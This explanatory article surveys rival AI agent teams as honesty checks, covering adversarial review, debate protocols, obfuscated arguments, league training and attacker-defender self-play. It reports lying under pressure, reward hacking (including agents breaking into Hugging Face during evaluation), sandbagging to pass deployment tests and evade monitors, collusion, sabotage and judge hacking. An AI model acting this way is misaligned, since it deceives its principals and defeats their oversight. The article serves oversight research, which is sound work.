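# Rival Teams of AI Agents as a Check on Honesty

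## What rival teams of AI agents are and what they are meant to catch

Rival teams of AI agents are groups in which some agents gain by finding fault with others' work. An AI agent is a large language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It takes an action, such as editing a file or running a search, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. Agents form an *agent collective* when they share a task and a person or organization has set their roles, communication channels and rewards. The *principal* is the person or organization they work for, who cannot check everything they do. Researchers disagree about whether rivalry inside a collective makes agents more honest and their work more reliable, or leads them to collude, sabotage each other and hide what they can do.

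Most collectives in use today are cooperative. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built two typical ones. In a simulated consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email each other until one agent writes a proposal for the client. In a software team, a project manager splits the job into tickets, and each coding agent asks a peer to approve its work. The peer can refuse, but gets no reward for doing so. A principal who adds rivalry to a group like this usually does so because they can no longer check the work alone.

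### Why the principal needs a checker

Part of the problem is the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became less detailed, as the share of changes with written comments fell from 39% to 21%. The company did not undo changes any more often than before, but that measure misses many kinds of defect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern in open-source AI research code. Humans reviewed AI-written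 changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because the work is also hard to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that even an expert would struggle to evaluate the full output of an autonomous agent directly. Developers therefore rely on automated tests, which agents learn to pass. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on tests they can see and on hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed essentially all the visible tests, but the shortfall on the hidden ones grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

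An agent may not be reliable at checking its own work. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, tested this on an accounting task with a known $40 discrepancy. A single agent found the discrepancy in six of ten trials and was equally confident in all ten. When they asked the agent to verify five of its correct answers, it abandoned three. A collective with separate critics that could veto the work got 18 of 20 right. These samples are tiny, and the gain may owe more to having a different agent check the work than to any opposition between the agents. Still, the results help explain why a principal would give the checking to another agent.

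### Three ways to arrange a rivalry

The checker's behavior depends on how it is rewarded. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a rule gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The model learns whatever scores well, which may differ from what the principal intended. For an agent whose training is over, "reward" can mean only an instruction that states what counts as winning. A game is *zero-sum* when any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other, as in chess. If the two payoffs always add up to one instead of zero, the incentives are the same, because one player can still gain only when the other loses.

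Red and blue teams are standard in computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a red team as one that imitates an attacker, a blue team as one that defends, and a white team as a neutral referee. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which both sides are language models that train at the same time. The attacker earns reward for making a defender fail, but nothing if its attack breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. It has to complete the task because a defender that refused every request would be safe but useless. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the same problem by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarding it for helping with them.

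In adversarial review, an *author* produces a piece of work, a *reviewer* looks for faults in it, and a *judge*, human or model, decides between them, which sets their rewards. In a simple version from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the author solves a mathematics problem, the reviewer criticizes the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the author's answer is right. If six of the eight votes favor the author, the author's reward is 0.75 and the reviewer's is 0.25. One model plays both author and reviewer, a form of *self-play*, in which a model improves by training against itself or its copies. In a *debate*, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, and only the winner gains. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a human to judge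 directly. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for one answer unopposed.

League training replaces the single opponent with a stored population of them. Its best-known use is AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that plain self-play can go in circles, as when an agent that favors rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, with no real progress. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the remedy in detail, which was to train agents with different jobs. Main agents play the whole league, and most often meet the opponents that beat them most. Main exploiters play only the current main agents. League exploiters play the whole league to find weaknesses that all its members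 share. All of them earn reward by winning, but they differ in whom they have to beat, so a main exploiter succeeds if it defeats the main agent, even if it would lose to everybody else.

### What a check should catch, and what it can cause

A reviewer may be looking for honest errors, the most common problem, in which an agent says something false that it believes, or for lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. The researchers gave a model a reason to say something false, then asked it about the same fact in neutral terms to learn what it believed, and compared the two answers. Across 27 models of that period, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The problem persists, and Anthropic reports that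 its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The difference between errors and lies matters to a principal because penalties for honest errors encourage care, while penalties for detected lies may encourage either honesty or lies that are harder to detect.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models 20 hard software problems after removing every trace of the answers from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the finished answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They rarely did so on easy problems. Reward hacking can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to build a new test of whether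 models overstep their scope.

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability. A reviewer who looks for faults may miss it, because work that falls short of an agent's ability can still be free of mistakes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model learned from its instructions that scoring above 50% would rule out its deployment. It scored lower than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model could sandbag in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

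The check can also cause failures of its own. *Collusion* is cooperation, at the principal's expense, between agents whose job was to check or compete with each other. It is *tacit* when they don't communicate about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion, where cooperation is unwanted, from miscoordination and conflict, where agents fail to cooperate although somebody wants them to. *Sabotage* is gaining an advantage over a rival by damaging its work or misreporting the work's quality. *Judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors or biases. Kenton and colleagues encountered it early. With no length limit, their reviewer wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. A 150-word cap restored the balance but left the reviewer less room to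 explain real flaws.

### One hundred pieces of work

Suppose an author team delivers 100 pieces of work, of which 20 contain a serious error. A rival team reviews them all and flags 70% of the bad pieces and 10% of the good ones. The judge then receives 14 true alarms and 8 false ones, and 6 bad pieces go unflagged. If the judge looks only at the flagged pieces, the outcome depends on how it handles those 22 alarms.

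| What the judge does | Bad pieces accepted | Good pieces rejected | Bad share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alarm | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Tosses a coin for each alarm (on average) | 13 | 4 | 15% |
| Upholds every alarm | 6 | 8 | 8% |
| Always tells true from false | 6 | 0 | 7% |

In the last two rows, a judge who believes everything the rival says delivers work with almost as few errors as a perfect judge does, but loses eight good pieces. No judge in the table catches the six errors that the rival missed.

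How far a judge can trust the rival's alarms also depends on the author team. If the author team improves until only 5 pieces in 100 are bad, a rival with the same skill as before produces on average 3.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. A judge who used to be right to trust the alarms would now be wrong nearly three times out of four.

All of this assumes the rival's behavior is fixed, but rewards and penalties will change it. Suppose the principal gives the rival a reward of 1 for each alarm the judge upholds and a penalty of *c* for each alarm the judge dismisses. If the judge upholds an alarm with probability *p*, the rival gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average by raising it, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, the rival should flag every piece that the judge has any chance of agreeing is a problem, perhaps all 100, and the judge would again have to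 read everything. With a penalty of 1, it should flag a piece only when the judge is more likely than not to agree, and with a penalty of 3, only when the chance is above three quarters.

But *p* is the chance that the judge agrees, and this equals the chance that the piece is bad only if the judge is never wrong. If the judge has a weakness, the rival can raise *p* by exploiting it, which may be easier than finding errors. The rule that Kenton and colleagues used has this problem, because their reviewer earns more with every vote against the author, whether the solution is right or wrong. In some runs they told the reviewer to confirm correct solutions, but it still earned nothing extra for doing so. A fixed reward would remove the incentive to raise false alarms, but also any incentive to search hard.

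Collusion, sabotage and judge hacking affect these numbers differently. A colluding rival doesn't report some errors it has found, so the number of true alarms falls below 14. A saboteur condemns good work, so the number of false alarms rises above 8. Judge hacking can change which alarms the judge believes without changing the alarms themselves.

These figures are rarely all available for real systems. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 financial analysis sessions of their collective. Critics sent work back and got it fixed in 351 sessions, and users rejected the result in another 41, or 7.9% of the total. The rejections give a rough count of the bad work that got past the critics, but nobody could measure how many of the critics' alarms were false, meaning that the work had been fine to begin with.

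Five arguments bear on whether a principal should employ such a rival. Supporters of debate hold that two opposed advocates, each rewarded only for winning, will show the judge flaws that the judge could not have found alone. Supporters of leagues think one opponent is too few, and that agents become reliable by facing a variety of opponents, including some kept only to find their weaknesses. A skeptic can answer that rivals who meet repeatedly may gain more by overlooking each other's faults than by exposing them. Another objection, familiar from contests between human workers, is that when only relative performance counts, an agent can gain as much by spoiling a competitor's work as by improving its own. Some designers would keep the check but drop the contest. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes one checking agent that sees a draft with its sources and another that sees the draft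 without them, so their independence comes from what each can see and requires no reward for winning.

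## The case for opposed advocates and debate

Courts let a prosecutor and a defense lawyer each argue one side without expecting either to be impartial. Economists defend this practice on the grounds that someone who cannot check an investigator's work may learn more from two partisans than from one neutral investigator, because each partisan has an incentive to look for what the other would leave out. Debate between AI agents uses the same idea and adds a procedure for narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it.

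### Why one investigator stops halfway

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered a principal who cannot verify how hard an investigator has searched and cannot write a contract that bases pay on the evidence itself. The principal can therefore tie the investigator's pay only to the decision that follows. AI agents are in a similar position when their reward depends only on a judge's verdict.

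*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model with three possible decisions. Suppose a company can expand a product, drop it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding and, independently, evidence for dropping. The company should act if it has only one kind of evidence, and leave the product alone if it has both or neither. Searching for either kind costs an investigator $600 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time.

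A bonus for leaving the product alone would reward an investigator who did nothing, so the company has to offer the bonus for a change. An investigator who searches on one side has a 40% chance of earning it. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 48%, because finding evidence on both sides cancels out and earns nothing. The bonus has to be $7,500 for this 8-point gain to cover the $600 cost of the second search, and the company pays $3,600 on average for $1,200 of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second search would not raise the chance at all, and no bonus would be large enough to justify it.

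Even the $7,500 bonus works only if the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator who tries one side first and finds something will stop, since a second find would forfeit the bonus. One who already has both kinds of evidence will want to hide one of them. Beniers and colleagues assume that evidence is not hidden, but hiding may be the more important problem with AI agents, because the incentive to hide remains even when searching costs nothing.

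Suppose the company hires two advocates and pays one only if the company expands the product and the other only if the company drops it. Each advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so a $2,500 bonus covers each advocate's $600 of effort on average. The company's average bill falls to $1,200, the cost of both advocates' work. Neither advocate gains by stopping early, because the company never decides in their favor without evidence. Each would still hide evidence that hurt their own cause, but the other advocate is looking for that evidence.

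Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, found that partisans still cost less than impartial agents when the principal can base pay on the information they provide and not just on the decision. A single partisan is a poor substitute for a pair, though. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found that a single adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker searches harder but reveals less of what they find.

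The order in which the advocates search also matters. If both search over the same period and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and has no reason to continue. Beniers and colleagues show that the principal then also has to pay when the status quo is kept, which sometimes means paying advocates who found nothing. Their remedy is for the advocates to search in turn, which slows the decision but lets the principal set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. In the example, if the first advocate has found evidence for expanding, the company would offer the second $1,500 for evidence that brings the decision back to leaving the product alone. Adversarial review already follows this order because the reviewer starts from the author's finished work.

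### When competing parties reveal everything

Sometimes the parties already have the evidence, and the principal only needs them to disclose it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. In its model, a party can conceal evidence but cannot forge it.

Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. If a seller has a test report but doesn't show it, a buyer who knows about the report should assume the worst possible result. Any seller with a better result will therefore show it. But this only works if the buyer knows that the report exists and which results the seller would want to hide. A less informed buyer might think the seller has nothing to report.

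Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect such a buyer. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, it does so under the further condition that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever the truth is. Two parties with directly opposed interests in a yes-or-no decision meet this condition, because any fact that hurts one helps the other. Two AI agents that would both lose their jobs if the principal learned of a fault in their shared tools do not meet it, however hard they compete over everything else. Such a shared interest can lead to collusion, which has its own section below.

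In both economic models, nobody can invent evidence, but language models can do so easily. A theory of AI debate therefore needs some way for the judge to tell true statements from false ones.

### From a large claim to one checkable step

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that made the most useful true points. The game assigns no sides, so both agents may give the same answer if it seems easiest to defend.

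The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent does best by giving an answer its opponent cannot refute, and training should push both agents toward honest answers. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may be true for only some judges and questions.

They are optimistic because a reviewer only has to refute one part of an argument, not all of it. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an author claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are actually 11. The rules require the author to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the reviewer then chooses which half to dispute.

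| Range in dispute | Author's count | Author's split | Half the reviewer disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 1 at 27, 0 at 28 | 27 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and whether 27 is prime. The author loses because 27 is 3 times 9. The author could have put the error somewhere else, but a false total always leaves at least one half with a false count, which the reviewer can choose. If the author had given the correct total of 11 and split the range truthfully, the reviewer would have had no false count to challenge. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

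Debates in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine an author defending a large change to a program. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

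Irving and colleagues describe the power of this procedure using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An amount of work is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A judge limited to polynomial work can solve some problems alone. With one agent proposing solutions, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. With two agents debating over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One is determining who would win a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, which the judge could do by watching two perfect players and counting the score.

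The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. It shows that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what debate can establish if the debaters are strong enough.

They also answer two objections. The first is that training agents to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. They reply that a softer rule that rewarded both agents for honesty would need a definition of honesty, and without one the agents could agree on a consistent lie. The second is that some questions are too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length. For these, they say the judge should let an agent win by admitting ignorance, if it can defend the admission against an opponent that claims to know the answer.

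Language models in 2018 could not yet debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though its opponent could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

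The liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without that rule, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%, because the liar could change its claim as the game went on. The remaining successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was especially easy, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Similarly, a reviewer may know that a claim is false and still lose because the rules don't let it show the relevant evidence.

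The experiment's setup also favored debate. The players could not lie about the pixels themselves, and they chose each move with a search program that could query the judge thousands of times first.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. It did not arise in the debate about primes, because the reviewer always knew which half was wrong.

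They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Well-known tests can quickly show that such a number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose an author claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. The reviewer knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the reviewer guesses, the author splits the chosen range again and the reviewer must guess again. Reaching a factor this way would take about a thousand correct guesses in a row.

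A judge might see through this particular trick, because the reviewer can explain that factoring is hard and that a failure to find factors therefore means little. Barnes and Christiano could not find any such giveaway in their physics debates. In their recipe for building the arguments, the dishonest debater picks a related statement that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the statement is true and supports their answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or collected several plausible false premises that make a false conclusion easy to defend.

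An honest argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and neither debater can find it, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find nothing wrong 98% of the time. A dishonest reviewer can also insist that a sound argument has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments in which the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide correctly, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

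The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes a reviewer with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only the conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check this way.

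### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to require the author to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The reviewer points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The reviewer can find any error by going through the steps in order.

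In one debate protocol, the honest side can provably win with little more computing than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol also uses *cross-examination*, in which one debater questions a separate copy of the other that has not seen the rest of the debate. A liar then has to keep its story consistent across copies that cannot communicate.

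Human judgments vary, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose an author is surveying studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one for a clear flaw. The author has to estimate what fraction of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If the reviewer disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters, and the author wins if the result is close enough to the estimate.

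This version requires that small errors in these estimates do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the errors can add up. It does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the paper's constants and *K* equal to 1, settling a single dispute would take roughly 20 million samples, although a machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem is better evidence of how the number of judgments grows than of the number itself.

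The more basic limitation is that the author must be able to produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in steps a human can judge. An experienced programmer may see at once that a design will fail, but need many pages to prove it to someone who has never programmed. If the author must write all those pages, debate loses much of its original appeal, which was that the agents could go straight to the disputed point.

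### Making the author find the weak point

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, still narrows the dispute but changes who has to locate the error. The author (the "prover") breaks a claim into smaller claims. The reviewer (the "estimator") only states how likely each one is to be true. The author then picks one and bets that the reviewer's probability is too high or too low. The reviewer's estimates for the next, smaller claims settle the bet, except in the last round, when a human judgment settles it. The author also receives a starting reward, which is larger when the reviewer's first estimate agrees with the author's answer.

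For example, an author falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and the possible range for the smaller factor is divided into ten parts. The reviewer knows that exactly one part contains the factor but not which, so it gives each part a 90% chance of being empty. If the author picks a part and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The author could do better only if it knew where the factor is. The reviewer also gave the original claim almost no chance of being true, so the author's starting reward is close to zero, and hiding the flaw from both sides now hurts the author.

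The protocol's guarantee for honest authors depends on *stability*, a condition on how errors in the smaller claims affect the larger one. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A smaller ρ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that a majority did. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof whose steps must all be right, a single error can make the conclusion wrong, so ρ is 10 for a proof with ten steps and 100 for one with a hundred.

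An honest author can therefore win with an argument that draws on much independent evidence, if it can answer every smaller claim correctly. If it has only a long, delicate chain of reasoning, it may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot be used to distinguish a delicate true argument from an obfuscated false one, and they would rather reject both. The protection against false arguments does not require stability. The researchers suggest that authors could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and save this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

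An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the proof. The corrected theorem still leaves a large gap between what is possible and what training would find:

- The proof shows that a good enough reviewer exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the right answers, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such a reviewer in some other way.
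- The bound on the reviewer's computing grows about eightfold with each additional claim per round, so the author can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.
- The difference in reward between honest and dishonest authors shrinks with every round. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, it takes on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. With a ρ of 10, it takes about 100,000.

The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. It gives the author an incentive to answer correctly but does not ensure that the judge will be right in any particular debate.

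### What the judge has to get right

All of these protocols reduce a dispute to something small and rely on a human to judge it correctly. The theory can handle judges who disagree or make random mistakes, because a larger sample averages these out, but it offers much less when judges consistently make the same mistake. A debater who knows of such a mistake can steer the dispute toward it, and adding more judges with the same bias will not help. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong about some set of questions as an open problem, and their prover-estimator paper still lists systematic human error as unsolved.

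Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They also worried that a judge might have to check a step in a proof without understanding the concepts in it, or follow a debate of 100 statements while able to keep only three in mind at once. They expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether people are above it. Experiments so far suggest that whether debate helps depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave most weaker language models no comparable benefit.

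Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the judge always reaches the right verdict, an agent can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose the set that serves some other purpose. An agent might win a debate about whether a drug works while selecting evidence that also makes its manufacturer look trustworthy. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge has to tolerate small errors in a debater's estimates, so the debater can skew each one slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues show that the information a debater can pass to the judge through these errors can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds, which leaves less room for this but gives the judge more work.

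## The case for training against a league of opponents

The theorems about debate concern how an agent would fare against the best possible opponent. In training, the agent faces whichever opponent the designers provide, and it can win by learning that opponent's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as overfitting to the other agents' *policies*, the rules by which they choose their actions. For example, a reviewer that trains against an author who always hides errors in the arithmetic may become very good at checking sums but never learn to check a citation. Training against a league of opponents is meant to prevent this overfitting.

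### How self-play goes in circles

Letting the opponent learn as well solves only part of the problem, because training can still go around the rock-paper-scissors circle described earlier. Each new version beats the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress even when the agent is back where it started. The same could happen to a reviewer. If the author moves its errors from the arithmetic to the citations, the reviewer could learn to check citations but forget how to check arithmetic, and arithmetic errors would get past it again.

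An older remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each new version trains against all past versions equally often. The table gives each move's average score against the past versions, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Past versions | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| Rock, paper, paper | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Paper or scissors |
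| Rock, paper, paper, scissors | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Scissors |

The newest version still changes its move, but less and less often, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the whole record approach one third each. That mixture is the game's *Nash equilibrium* strategy. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including unfamiliar ones. This guarantee is the main theoretical reason for training against a population.

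### How AlphaStar's league works

Fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues kept the stored opponents but changed how often the agent plays each one.

All the agents in their league began by imitating human players, using 971,000 recorded games. They then learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At intervals, the system saved a copy of each agent and kept it in the league as an opponent that no longer learned. Three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters trained at once. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

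A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against old main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. A main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. The system then saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, an agent trained to imitate humans. League exploiters had to reach the same win rate against every player in the league, and were reset a quarter of the time. The resets encouraged variety and let exploiters specialize.

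The system chose past opponents using the learning agent's win rate *w* against each candidate. It gave each candidate a weight of (1 − *w*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents, and divided each weight by the total. Suppose the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time.

| Win rate against the opponent | Share with equal weights | Share with *p* = 1 | Share with *p* = 2 | Share with weight *w*(1 − *w*) |
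|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second rule, which Vinyals and colleagues used for main exploiters and struggling main agents. It favors opponents of similar strength, because an agent learns little from matches it has no chance of winning.

Weighting by difficulty matters most when few opponents exploit a weakness. For example, an agent might beat 99 past players 95% of the time and one specialist only 5% of the time. Its average win rate would still be 94%, and with equal weights it would meet the specialist in one game out of a hundred. With *p* = 2, it would meet the specialist in 78% of its games until it learned to beat it more often.

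Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup. Main agents alone reached a playing-strength rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play also produced strong players, but they lost more of their ability to beat past versions. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% when half the games were against past opponents chosen by weighted sampling.

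In the full league, the researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. The exploiters had become specialists that beat each other in cycles, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones. This is good evidence that training against narrow opponents in a league can produce a robust player, at least in StarCraft.

AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, but that doesn't show that they had no weaknesses left. They played under anonymous accounts, so the matches did not test whether somebody could find a winning trick and repeat it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters were.

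### What the theory guarantees

AlphaStar's league resembles a more general method that Lanctot and colleagues had already proposed, called *policy-space response oracles*. Each side starts with one policy, and the procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, and decide how often each side should use each of its policies.
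3. For each side, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table.

Different choices in the second step give different training methods. If all the weight is on the latest opponent, the procedure can cycle, as described above. If the weights are equal, it is fictitious play. If each side uses the equilibrium of the small game, it is an older method called *double oracle*, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if the third step always finds a best response.

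That may take a very long time. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the procedure has to add every possible strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes the guarantee as holding in the limit, as long as each side keeps adding new policies. A language model has far too many possible policies for a league to try them all.

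The third step is also less reliable in practice than in theory. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. If an exploiter fails to beat the main agent, the designers can't tell from the win rate alone whether the main agent is robust or the exploiter trained badly.

Finally, the theoretical guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019). Many contests between language models are not zero-sum, because designers also reward the defender for being useful. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) keeps the game zero-sum by giving the attacker the negative of the defender's average reward. But its attacker also writes the defender's tasks, so it could gain by writing impossible ones unless another rule prevents this.

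### Attackers and defenders that are language models

So far, researchers have used these methods with language models mostly to make them resist attacks. The simplest version has no stored opponents. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle, the defender answers, and a separate classifier judges the result. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those.

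Self-play sometimes made the defender safer than training it on a fixed set of attacks did. On one test of disguised harmful requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5% and self-play to 37.2%. On another test, the two methods did about equally well, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play helped less against an outside attacker that could adapt over a whole conversation, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

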